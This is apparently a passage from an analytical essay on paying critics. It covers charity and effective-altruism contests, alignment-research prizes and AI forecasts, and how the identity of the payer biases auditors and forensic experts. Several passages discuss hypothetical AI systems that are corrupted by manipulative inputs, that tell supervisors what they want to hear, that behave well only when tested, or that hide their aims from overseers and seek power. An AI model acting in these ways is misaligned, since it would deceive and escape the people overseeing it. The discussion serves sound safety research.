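Overall, GiveWell expected that the entries might move money between programmes but were unlikely to add or remove any recommended charity. It also learned that its work was hard to follow, since some entrants proposed changes very similar to what it was already doing. The contest could still have been good value. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) argues that even a tiny improvement is worth paying for when an organisation gives away tens of millions of dollars. If redirecting between $2 million and $8 million made that money do 10 per cent more good, the gain would be worth $200,000 to $800,000.

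GiveWell's own staff later had a larger effect. In 2023 they looked for weaknesses in the case for its four top charities, and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) estimates that this work led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to forgo about $20 million in others. GiveWell made roughly $340 million in grants that year. Most of the difference came from checking figures on disease against more than one source.

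This is not a fair test of salaries against prizes. The staff could examine anything and put their findings into practice themselves, whereas contestants had less than two months and had to address the published models. GiveWell also estimated the effects of its own work. Still, inside knowledge of the organisation and the time to use it may help a critic more than the chance of a $20,000 prize.

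### Do hosts reward comfortable criticism?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz entered the effective altruism contest with a critique of the contest itself, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He welcomed the prize money but argued that the announcement invited criticism only within the movement's existing framework. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organisers took for granted, including utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total wellbeing) and a preference for things that can be measured.

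Mowshowitz cited the judging criteria as evidence. The organisers said they wanted to reward entries that changed their minds about something important, but they would also look for seven virtues, such as being constructive. Mowshowitz thought critics would take "constructive" to mean that they shouldn't point out a problem without offering a solution. Someone who believed a whole programme should stop would then have little reason to enter. He also objected that the judges were all insiders, although he accepted that outsiders would struggle to say whether an entry had changed insiders' minds.

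The blogger Scott Alexander also thought that organisations prefer comfortable criticism, but disagreed about which kind is comfortable. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he said his argument was the opposite of the idea that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off sweeping criticism. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander (2022) compared a detailed critique of one funder's grants for criminal justice reform with a broad attack on the movement's individualism. He could predict the broad attack's conclusion fairly well, but could not have guessed the detailed critique's conclusion before reading it.

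Michael Plant, who co-wrote the deworming critique, made a similar complaint about GiveWell's contest. The rules excluded proposals for different programmes and "purely subjective arguments", so he thought GiveWell was really asking people to check its working. Arjmand replied that GiveWell chose a narrow scope so that it could compare the entries properly and use them in decisions due at the end of the year. GiveWell welcomed broader criticism outside the contest.

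The organisers of the effective altruism contest also tried to protect unpopular entries. An entry could win with strong support from a few judges, because requiring every judge to be satisfied would have favoured uncontroversial work. Judges with a conflict of interest generally stood aside. The judges awarded Mowshowitz $1,000, although many of them disagreed with his claims.

Mowshowitz had said the list of winners would be an informative experiment. The table groups the 31 winning entries by what they criticised, mostly following the organisers' headings.

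| Target | Winning entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Particular organisations | 9 | $44,000 |
| Particular claims, such as forecasts about AI and the climate | 5 | $32,000 |
| Philosophical arguments | 8 | $27,000 |
| The movement's culture and practices | 9 | $17,000 |

The results give Mowshowitz some support. Criticism of the movement itself won often but earned only 14 per cent of the money and none of the three top prizes. The largest award went to Alex Bates for a critique of GiveWell's model. *Alex Bates Change Our Mind Contest entry*, a version he sent to GiveWell, calls the model "of very high quality" and says that almost none of its errors substantially changed the conclusions.

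But the judges did reward challenges to basic assumptions. One of the $20,000 entries rejected the usual assumption in population ethics that there is an objective account of what makes outcomes good. A smaller prize went to an attack on expected utility theory, the standard method of weighing uncertain outcomes. Specific criticism of powerful organisations also won, though we might have expected otherwise from Alexander's argument. A critique of $200 million in grants by Open Philanthropy, a major funder, won $5,000, as did an anonymous critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was helping to run the contest.

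GiveWell also paid for criticism that it later rejected, including Haber's main proposal and Kulgod's. It seems to have rewarded entries for being worth investigating, whether or not it agreed with them. Plant's objection still holds, because the rules excluded the critics who would have proposed different programmes.

A list of winners can't settle the question without a similar breakdown of the losers. One reader counted only four winning entries as criticism of effective altruism itself. If about 44 of the 341 entries were of that kind, they won about as often as the rest. If 100 were, they won much less often. Even a full breakdown wouldn't show how many people read the announcement and decided not to enter.

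The most troubling example involves the contest's own funding, which came from the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A losing entry argued that the movement was failing to acknowledge the conflicts of interest created by its reliance on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed in November 2022, soon after the judges announced the results. A judge later listed the entry among the submissions worth highlighting, but disagreed with some of its claims. A LessWrong reader thought Mowshowitz's essay had aged very well, since the contest had done nothing to prevent the FTX disaster. Mowshowitz doubted that the essay had changed any minds and said he wouldn't bother to write it again.

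The losing entry did not predict the collapse, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight. Insiders may have rejected it because its arguments were weak or because they found it unwelcome, and the published results don't show which. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 for his own critique of the movement, had suggested adding a second panel of judges who strongly opposed effective altruism. If both panels scored every entry independently, the organisers could look closely at those that only the opponents rated highly.

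## Payments for criticism of alignment research and AI forecasts

A critic of an alignment plan usually has to judge how a method would work on AI systems that nobody has built, whereas charity models like GiveWell's can use data from past programmes. Since 2018, researchers, funders and forecasters have offered between $40 and $1.5 million for this kind of criticism. Some of the criticism they received was deep, but it is hard to show that the money produced it, and in one case the top prize went to someone who hadn't entered.

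### A prize for showing that a plan is doomed

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment, iterated amplification, would fail. In each round of iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the person and the assistants working together, and copies of the new AI become the assistants for the next round. After many rounds, the AI might be far more capable than the person. Christiano hoped that it would still be "corrigible", meaning roughly that it would try to help its user and keep the user in control.

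A manipulative argument or other harmful input could corrupt one assistant and spread to the rest. To prevent this, Christiano proposed letting each assistant see only a tiny part of any problem. He guessed that an assistant would be safe if it could receive about 10⁸ different inputs, and unsafe if it could receive 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these numbers correspond to inputs of two words and about seven words.

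All three winning entries were about this remedy. Wei Dai won $5,000 for comparing helpfulness to translation. A good translator knows more about a language than she can explain, and can use that knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence. Dai argued that people understand how to be helpful in a similar way. An assistant that sees only a few words at a time would take requests too literally, while one that sees more could be corrupted. Dai also argued that the obvious fix, letting the system learn about helpfulness from outside texts and people, runs into the same dilemma.

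Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument based on a type of attack from computer security. Hackers can sometimes attack a program without adding any code, by making it run harmless fragments of its own code in a harmful order. Langlois argued in a comment on the prize that an attacker might similarly get the assistants to carry out a harmful program between them, even if no single assistant could be corrupted. Langlois credited William Saunders with the further concern that assistants who see so little may be worse at noticing the attack.

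Saunders won $2,000 for explaining that the plan had two versions. In one, the assistants see whole problems, so the AI can learn to reason as people do but is easier to attack. In the other, they see only fragments, which may be safer but requires somebody to first work out how to break human reasoning into tiny explicit steps. Saunders warned that people might be crediting a single plan with the advantages of both versions.

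These objections are fundamental because the plan loses its main protection against manipulation if the remedy fails. Christiano had asked critics to raise a problem, explore the plausible responses and show that the natural fixes fail, and Dai came closest to doing so.

The effect on Christiano seems to have been modest. He said the process had helped clarify his thinking and shown him where to explain his work better, but he did not say he was giving up the approach. He told Dai that the objection was reasonable but not decisive. Dai later concluded that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, although Christiano thought the post was a fair response to what he had published.

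The prize probably didn't prompt the best entry. Christiano's rules allowed work published before he announced the prize, and Dai had not submitted his post, so Christiano had to ask whether he could count it. Another critic raised an objection in the same discussion but declined to compete because he was judging a different alignment prize and didn't need the money.

Unpaid criticism had also changed Christiano's mind before. When someone asked for examples, he mentioned a comment that had forced him to lower his overall goals and posts that had made him pessimistic about two technical methods. These appear to have changed his views more than the prize entries did, though he was choosing the best examples from a longer period.

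### Clear criticism and deep criticism at AI-Plans

AI-Plans is a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them. In August 2023 it began running "critique-a-thons", the first with a proposed prize fund of $500. The December event offered $1,000 in two stages. In the first, the people who added the most critiques to the site shared $200, not counting critiques that other users had voted below zero. In the second, worth $800, participants worked in pairs. One argued that a critique was right and the other that it was wrong, and they swapped sides the next day before writing it up. Judges then scored the write-ups without knowing who had written them.

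The first stage gave people a reason to write ten quick objections instead of one good one. The second was better designed, because a critic who has to argue against her own objection may discover that it fails. But the top prize was $400, which would pay for only eight hours of our expert's time even if she were certain to win. One earlier participant recommended the event partly because few people had entered before, so a few hours' work could earn some easy money.

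Most of the published critiques are short, and many are shallow. Two critiques of the same paper on AI agents and social rules both said that it ignored deceptive agents. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the judges, repeatedly called entries "too shallow". He wanted critics to ask whether a method would still work on AI systems much more capable than today's. He said a compelling critique of one proposal would either find clever holes in it or explain why there could be none.

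The scoring did not reward depth much either. The table shows the marks out of 10 for two critiques of an OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The first, by Momom2 and AIPanic, praised the paper's presentation and called some of its tests inadequate, including one based on chess. The second, by Tetraspace, pointed out that the strong model might learn either to tell the truth or to say what its supervisor would believe. Its answers would be the same in either case on every question the supervisor can check.

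| Judge | Momom2 and AIPanic | Tetraspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | Accuracy 9, communication 9 | Communication 5 |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Accuracy 7, communication 7 | Accuracy 4.5, communication 4 |
| Nate Soares | Overall 2 | Overall 3 |
| Anonymous researcher | Accuracy 4, communication 6 | Accuracy 2, communication 3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The first critique came third in the whole event. Tetraspace's objection closely resembles the one about a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Soares preferred Tetraspace's objection because it at least attempted the deeper problem, but the organisers averaged all the scores equally, so clear writing counted about as much as accuracy. Soares's score was also only one of seven for the third-placed entry.

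Tetraspace may still have been wrong. The anonymous judge thought the paper's results were substantial evidence against this worry, since the strong model had not simply copied the weak one's mistakes. Segerie found the critique unclear, which is a fault if the people who wrote a plan are supposed to respond to the criticism. The organisers could have asked for a separate mark for depth and then decided how much clarity should count.

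AI-Plans intended to send the criticism to the researchers whose work was criticized. The published results include only the scores and the judges' comments, so they don't show whether anyone changed a plan.

### Up to $1.5 million for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, which had paid for the effective altruism contest, announced a far larger prize in September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) stated three of the fund's beliefs as probabilities and offered money to anyone who could change these probabilities by enough. AGI here means, roughly, AI that could cheaply replace human workers in any job, or that would transform the world as much.

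| Belief | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

By Bayes' rule, moving the fund from 15 per cent to 7 per cent required evidence about 2.3 times as likely in a world that avoids the catastrophe as in one that suffers it. This is the ratio of the odds at 15 per cent (0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18) to the odds at 7 per cent (about 0.075). Moving the fund below 3 per cent required evidence 5.7 times as likely. Moving it above 75 per cent required evidence 17 times as likely in a world that suffers the catastrophe, so pessimists needed much stronger evidence to win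 the same $1.5 million.

Under this arrangement, critics knew exactly what the payer believed and what would count as success. But the size of a shift in belief is a poor measure of how deep a criticism is. Suppose the fund had four independent reasons for its 15 per cent estimate, and a critic refuted one. Her criticism would be deep, because it defeated a whole line of argument, but the estimate might fall only to 12 per cent.

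The fund allowed for this to some extent. It offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if no probability crossed a threshold, and another $200,000 for a new standard analysis, which could have supported the fund's view. It also guaranteed at least $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to three to ten others. A separate panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term predictions, could recommend awards that the fund had missed.

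Unlike Christiano, the fund accepted only work published after the announcement. That made the prize a fairer test of whether money could produce new arguments, and Nick Beckstead and colleagues described it as a bold test of prizes as a way of giving. The test was never completed because FTX collapsed that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid out and advising participants to save their work for another contest. The risk that the payer runs out of money makes a prize less worth a critic's time, and a fee paid partly in advance would reduce that risk.

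Open Philanthropy ran that other contest in 2023, received 135 entries and awarded prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Some entrants may have started their work hoping to win the Future Fund's money, so it is hard to attribute the results to either prize.

One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. In a standard economic model, the long-run interest rate after inflation is roughly

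r = ρ + d + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, d is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and investors expect growth to rise from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the interest rate should rise by 8 percentage points, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction should add 5 points, since savings are worthless to the dead. Real interest rates were much lower than either forecast implies, so investors apparently expected neither. The argument gives a reason to doubt forecasts of imminent AGI without finding a mistake in any of them. A reader who thinks that investors have overlooked AI can accept the whole calculation and keep her forecast.

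Quintin Pope's essay, which won the other first prize, instead disputed an inference from human evolution to AI. Some researchers fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope argued that human abilities leapt ahead because culture let people pass on what they learned. Before that, each person learned much faster than evolution changed the brain, but most of that knowledge died with them. AI training has no comparable gap to close, he argued, so the precedent doesn't apply. His objection is a defeater for the argument from evolution, but AI abilities could still leap ahead for another reason.

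The judges attached caveats to their choices, and some readers complained that they couldn't tell which points had persuaded the judges. A winning essay might have changed a funder's mind, or it might have argued well for a view that the funder still rejected. Judges could show which by publishing their probabilities before and after reading each winner, with a sentence on the argument that changed them. Other researchers could then build on that argument or rebut it.

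Open Philanthropy said the best recent challenge to its view of AI came from work outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for this work, a tournament in which forecasters and specialists estimated the risks of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy had provided no money specifically for the tournament, which ended in October 2022, so the award did not cause the work. By then it had also recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

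Open Philanthropy had tried commissioning criticism too. It asked a group of reviewers to assess a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith split the question into six steps, from whether such systems would be feasible by 2070 to whether their takeover would be a catastrophe, and multiplied the probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

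A reviewer could therefore say exactly which step she rejected and how that changed the final probability. The third step, for example, was that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. A reviewer who thought this 80 per cent likely instead of 40, and accepted the other estimates, would double the final probability to about 10 per cent.

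In the Future Fund's announcement, Beckstead wrote that these reviews had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes. That standard was hard to meet. A large prize required a large change in the fund's beliefs, and Beckstead already thought Carlsmith's probabilities fairly reasonable, so a careful reviewer who agreed with most of the report would not have qualified. We also can't conclude from the comment that fees work worse than prizes without knowing what, if anything, the reviewers earned.

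### Bets and bounties on AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story about how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The AI Futures Project reported that it offered bounties for criticism and asked sceptics to challenge it to bets, which many did.

A bet pays a critic for being right, so nobody has to judge how persuasive she is, but it doesn't pay her to explain her reasoning. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some event in the story will happen by its stated date, and one of the authors offers her an even $1,000 bet that it will. She expects to gain $600 (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000) whether she has spent ten minutes on the question or three weeks. She also has a reason to withhold her best arguments until the bet is agreed, because they might persuade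 the author to withdraw the offer.

The authors had also hoped readers would write alternative scenarios, and at least one did. Writing a scenario requires more of a critic than betting does, because she has to say what she thinks will happen instead.

The most thorough criticism of the forecast came from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who examined the mathematics behind its dates. One version of the model assumed that the length of the tasks AI could complete would keep doubling, and that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all of them is

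5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

however many doublings there are. The model therefore predicts that AI will handle tasks of any length in a little over four years, almost regardless of how capable it is at the start. Titotal objected that the assumed shape of the curve was doing most of the work, with little evidence to support it.

This is a deep criticism because changing that one assumption moves the dates a long way, although a flaw in the model doesn't show that the dates are wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, checked titotal's draft for factual errors. He disagreed about methods and philosophy but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. The project released a new model in December 2025. Titotal seems to have spent many hours on the critique out of a strong dislike of bad models, and it is unclear whether the bounties helped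 prompt it.

### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

The people who ran the AI Alignment Prize had to consider this question. Christiano funded the prize and judged the first round with Vladimir Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz, who later criticised the effective altruism contest. The prize rewarded any kind of alignment research, not only criticism, but its history is relevant because many people do both.

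The first round of the AI Alignment Prize, at the end of 2017, received more than 40 entries in two months. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared it a success in *From Announcement* and tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. The fourth round received only 10 entries in five and a half months, although the organisers awarded $20,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) then ended the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*.

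Average prize money per entry had risen from less than $375 to $2,000 while the number of entries fell. If money had been the main attraction, we would expect the better odds to draw people back. One commenter made this point to the organisers and suggested that the number of entries would settle above zero if they kept offering the prize. Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige mattered more. He also admitted that it wasn't fun to run a project that had stopped growing.

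Several readers gave another explanation. One had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners were mostly established people "who would have done their work anyway". Another looked at all 16 awards and could not find a winner who worked full-time on something other than alignment. A third said the polish of the winning entries had discouraged them.

The winners' accounts are more mixed. Alexander Turner, who shared first place in the fourth round, said he developed his entry for the third round while doing coursework and research on molecules. But he spent five to ten hours a week on the idea, and developed it first for an application to a research centre and then as a statistics project, so he had good reasons to do the work without a prize.

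The best evidence in the prize's favour concerns an essay setting out a mathematical research agenda. Its author said the essay would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have appeared much later, because they were normally reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. The money seems to have prompted them to write down ideas they already had. Similarly, a doctoral student who had entered Christiano's contest for criticism said that recognition and a little prize money would help them finish and release future work. Another person considered writing more to pursue the prize but did no extra work.

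Paying experts to write up criticisms they already have may cost much less than paying them to develop new ones. A specialist who has privately doubted a safety case for months might need only two days to set out her objection. At $500 a day, a $1,000 fee would cover the two days of writing but not the months of thought. A funder could ask experts what they already believe is wrong with a plan and pay them to write it up before offering a larger sum for new research.

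Even a prize that mostly rewards existing work can be worth its cost. If only one of the four winning entries in the last round was written because of the prize, the organisers effectively paid $20,000 for that entry. That is a lot for an essay, but not if its argument saves a research team from spending a year on a doomed plan. The judges' time also counts, and the organisers thought it was the larger cost.

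One commenter also defended paying top researchers at first, even for work they would have done anyway. If only a few people can make real progress, newcomers may need to see a reliable income before they spend six months developing an idea. On this view, a prize has to run for well over a year before anyone can judge it, so the AI Alignment Prize, which lasted about a year, doesn't refute the argument. Slepnev found the case for helping beginners more persuasive, and suggested gradual rewards such as a flat subsidy for study and mentoring.

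Some of the most useful criticism around the prize was unpaid. Another researcher, Abram Demski, commented that the most damning fault in Turner's idea was "clinginess". Turner had proposed an AI that avoids making any kind of change to the world that isn't on an approved list. A clingy version would also try to stop other people from making such changes. Turner spent about 13 hours working out and writing up a solution.

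None of these hosts compared paid critics with unpaid ones, and no known trial has done so for an AI safety plan. A funder could test a fee by paying a random half of the critics it recruits. A public prize is harder to test this way because everyone can see it. The funder could instead choose 20 agendas, announce prizes for a random ten, and count the deep new objections to each agenda. Critics might abandon the other ten agendas for those with prizes, so the funder would also need to check whether the total number of good objections had risen.

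## Who pays the critic, and whether the critic speaks freely

A critic who has found the main defeater of a safety case still has to decide whether to report it, and how bluntly. That decision may depend less on the size of her fee than on who pays it and what they could do for her later. Experiments with pollution auditors and expert witnesses show that people can report the same facts differently depending on who hired them. In India, auditors became much more honest once factories could no longer choose or pay them and somebody checked their work. But the safety case for a British military aircraft showed that independence alone does not guarantee a serious challenge.

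### How a payer can soften criticism

Suppose an AI company pays a critic a flat fee of $2,000 to review its safety case, and she hopes to get another $30,000 of work from the company later. If she thinks a harsh report would lower her chance of getting that work by 40 percentage points, she can expect to lose $12,000 on average by writing one. Doubling the flat fee wouldn't change that. If the company also doubled its fees for future work, her expected loss would rise to $24,000. So generous pay from the company under review can make a critic less candid, but the same pay from a foundation that wants to hear about flaws need not have that effect.

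The company can also get a mild report without pressuring anyone. If half of the qualified experts think the safety case is sound, and the company knows which ones from their earlier work, it can hire one of those experts, who may sincerely believe everything she writes.

A company can get a similar effect by controlling which reviews are published. Suppose five critics review the safety case independently, and each has a 40 per cent chance of reaching a favourable conclusion. If the company publishes only the most favourable report, there is a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that readers will see a favourable conclusion, even if all five critics were candid. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many reviews the company commissioned.

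Loyalty is harder to detect. A critic who spends weeks with a company's staff may start to see the problem as they do and give them the benefit of the doubt without noticing. In the laboratory game described earlier, reviewers whose earnings rose with the author's also had lower standards than unpaid reviewers, but they had an obvious financial motive.

If critics hired by companies are milder than critics hired by foundations, any of these could be the reason. To find out which, researchers need to compare the same critics' work for different payers, or give the same document to critics who believe different people hired them.

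### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit in which a private firm measures their air and water pollution. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, a firm could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing an inaccurate report. But regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit (at 50 rupees to the dollar), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

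Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. The reform ran for two years and had four parts:

- Choice of auditor: the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Source of pay: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
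- Checking: engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

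| Readings just below the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the engineers found that 59 per cent of these readings were over the limit, but the auditors had reported only 7 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

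Some factories under the old system were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to report a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So the old system encouraged auditors to be lazy as well as to flatter factories. A company that hires an undemanding critic may likewise get a shallow report that isn't candid, and may never learn about some of its strengths.

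The more honest audits led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution at factories with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of this, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. That fits the regulator's behaviour. It usually threatened to close factories or cut off their power when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Candid reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

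### How much of the improvement came from pay

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. So we can't say how much of the improvement came from the central fund, the random assignment or the checks. But some other results narrow down the effect pay could have had.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, the share of readings reported as legal was about 18 percentage points lower for factories under the reformed system. The reform therefore did more than attract honest firms. Extra money for equipment and staff can't fully explain the results either, because firms could have spent it at all their factories.

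The higher fee alone gave auditors no reason to be honest. The reform raised average pay by about $420, but unless they were caught, auditors would have received the increase whether they took the measurements or invented them, and taking them cost a typical auditor about $520 more. Duflo and colleagues expect that, without checks, auditors would have kept the increase or passed some of it back to the factories. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when inspections were reasonably likely.

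Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling during the first year, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so another change might explain the jump. Still, the timing suggests that the payments contributed, and average pay did not rise.

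A funder could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily. Checking the critics' work is harder, because nobody can re-measure the strength of an argument. A second critic could review a random fifth of the safety cases without seeing the first critic's report. If the first critic left out one serious objection, she might have missed it by accident, but if she kept missing objections that would embarrass the company and finding ones that wouldn't, the funder should stop hiring her.

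Assigning a different critic each year would also waste some of what each one learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer periods because they need time to understand a client's books. Similarly, a critic who needs three weeks to understand how a company monitors its models could serve a fixed term of several years, provided the company had no say in whether she got another.

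The same conflict of interest exists in finance, where companies that want to borrow money often pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

### Authors who approve their own reviews

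A market for freelance reviewers has also developed in academic publishing. LaLIST's *Rémunéré à l'examen par les pairs* (2026), a notice from a French research monitoring service, describes a preprint that found thousands of freelance job offers for assessing scientific papers. According to the notice, companies are paying researchers to review manuscripts for journals. The number of offers doesn't show how good the reviews are or who ultimately pays for them, and who pays could greatly affect how candid the reviewers are.

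Enago, a company that serves publishers and authors, recruits freelancers to judge whether a manuscript is ready for publication and which journals would suit it. Authors have good reason to want a harsh private review before they submit a paper, because a journal might otherwise find the same faults, but those who hope to show the review to other people have a reason to want a kind one. Similarly, an AI company may want blunt criticism of a draft safety case and later want a reassuring quotation.

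On ResearchHub, a website that pays $150 for a review, either the author who requested the review or the site's editors decide whether it deserves payment. A reviewer who needs the money and doesn't know the author may soften their criticism for fear of not being paid, even though many authors would no doubt approve a harsh review that helped them. A funder that pays for criticism of a company's safety case could avoid this problem by having someone outside the company approve the payment.

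### Experts who knew which side had hired them

People may also favour whoever hired them even when their pay doesn't depend on doing so. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, to score the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and the others to believe they were working for the defence.

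Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* gives the fullest account of the deception. The researchers offered free training in two tests of how dangerous an offender is, and the experts agreed to return and score files for $100 each. A lawyer then spoke to each expert for 15 minutes about the case and the side he claimed to represent. The files came from real past cases. Only four experts guessed they were in an experiment.

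One of the tests measures psychopathy, and a score of 30 or more usually counts as a danger sign. On average, experts working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher than experts working for the defence. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent.

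Experts on both sides earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, so the amount of pay cannot explain the gap. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who paid them. The lawyer's talk may have made the experts feel part of a team, and some may have hoped for more work. Without a group of unpaid experts who heard the same talk, we can't tell whether money was necessary.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the bias was much larger on the psychopathy test, which leaves more to the expert's judgement than the other test does. Someone reviewing a safety case has no scoring manual for deciding whether a model could hide its aims from its overseers, so loyalty could influence her even more.

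Murrie noted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias. But the experts weren't good at recognising it in themselves. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to the bias. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. A critic's assurance that the company did not influence her is therefore weak evidence, even if she is honest. It would be more useful to tell readers who hired her, who briefed her and whether she expects more work.

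A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse, along with a letter of instruction from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ clearly in how credible they found the allegation, but participants hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. This difference was only just statistically significant, and earlier experiments had also produced mixed results.

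Otzipka and Volbert told about half the participants to use a method borrowed from intelligence analysts. These participants marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each possible explanation, then favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no clear difference to the bias. A funder probably shouldn't rely on a checklist to keep a company's critics impartial.

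The letters may have mattered more. The letters from the defence and the victim's lawyer each stressed one side of the case, while the court's letter set out both. Participants working for the court found the case harder than those working for the defence did, perhaps because the court's letter had made them aware of the case's ambiguity. An AI company could give its critics the best objections it knows of along with its own argument, or let an outsider write the brief.

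### Critics who turn down the work

Critics also choose who pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About 68 per cent would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20 per cent would refuse all three. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse.

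The psychologists who refused to work for the prosecution but would work for others were the most opposed to the death penalty. Those who refused to work for any side were also more opposed than those who would work for any of them. So even if prosecutors chose at random from willing psychologists, their experts would support the death penalty more than the profession as a whole. Neal measured what people said they would do, so their actual choices may differ.

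The same selection effect could arise with AI companies. Suppose 40 out of 100 qualified critics deeply distrust a company and 60 do not. If 10 of the distrustful critics and 45 of the others would take its money, 82 per cent of the available critics come from the more trusting group. Choosing among them at random preserves the imbalance. Higher pay might bring in some of the people who refused, but anyone who objects to the company's money may object more to a larger sum. A foundation's money might attract them, though it could put off people who dislike the foundation.

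### The Nimrod safety case

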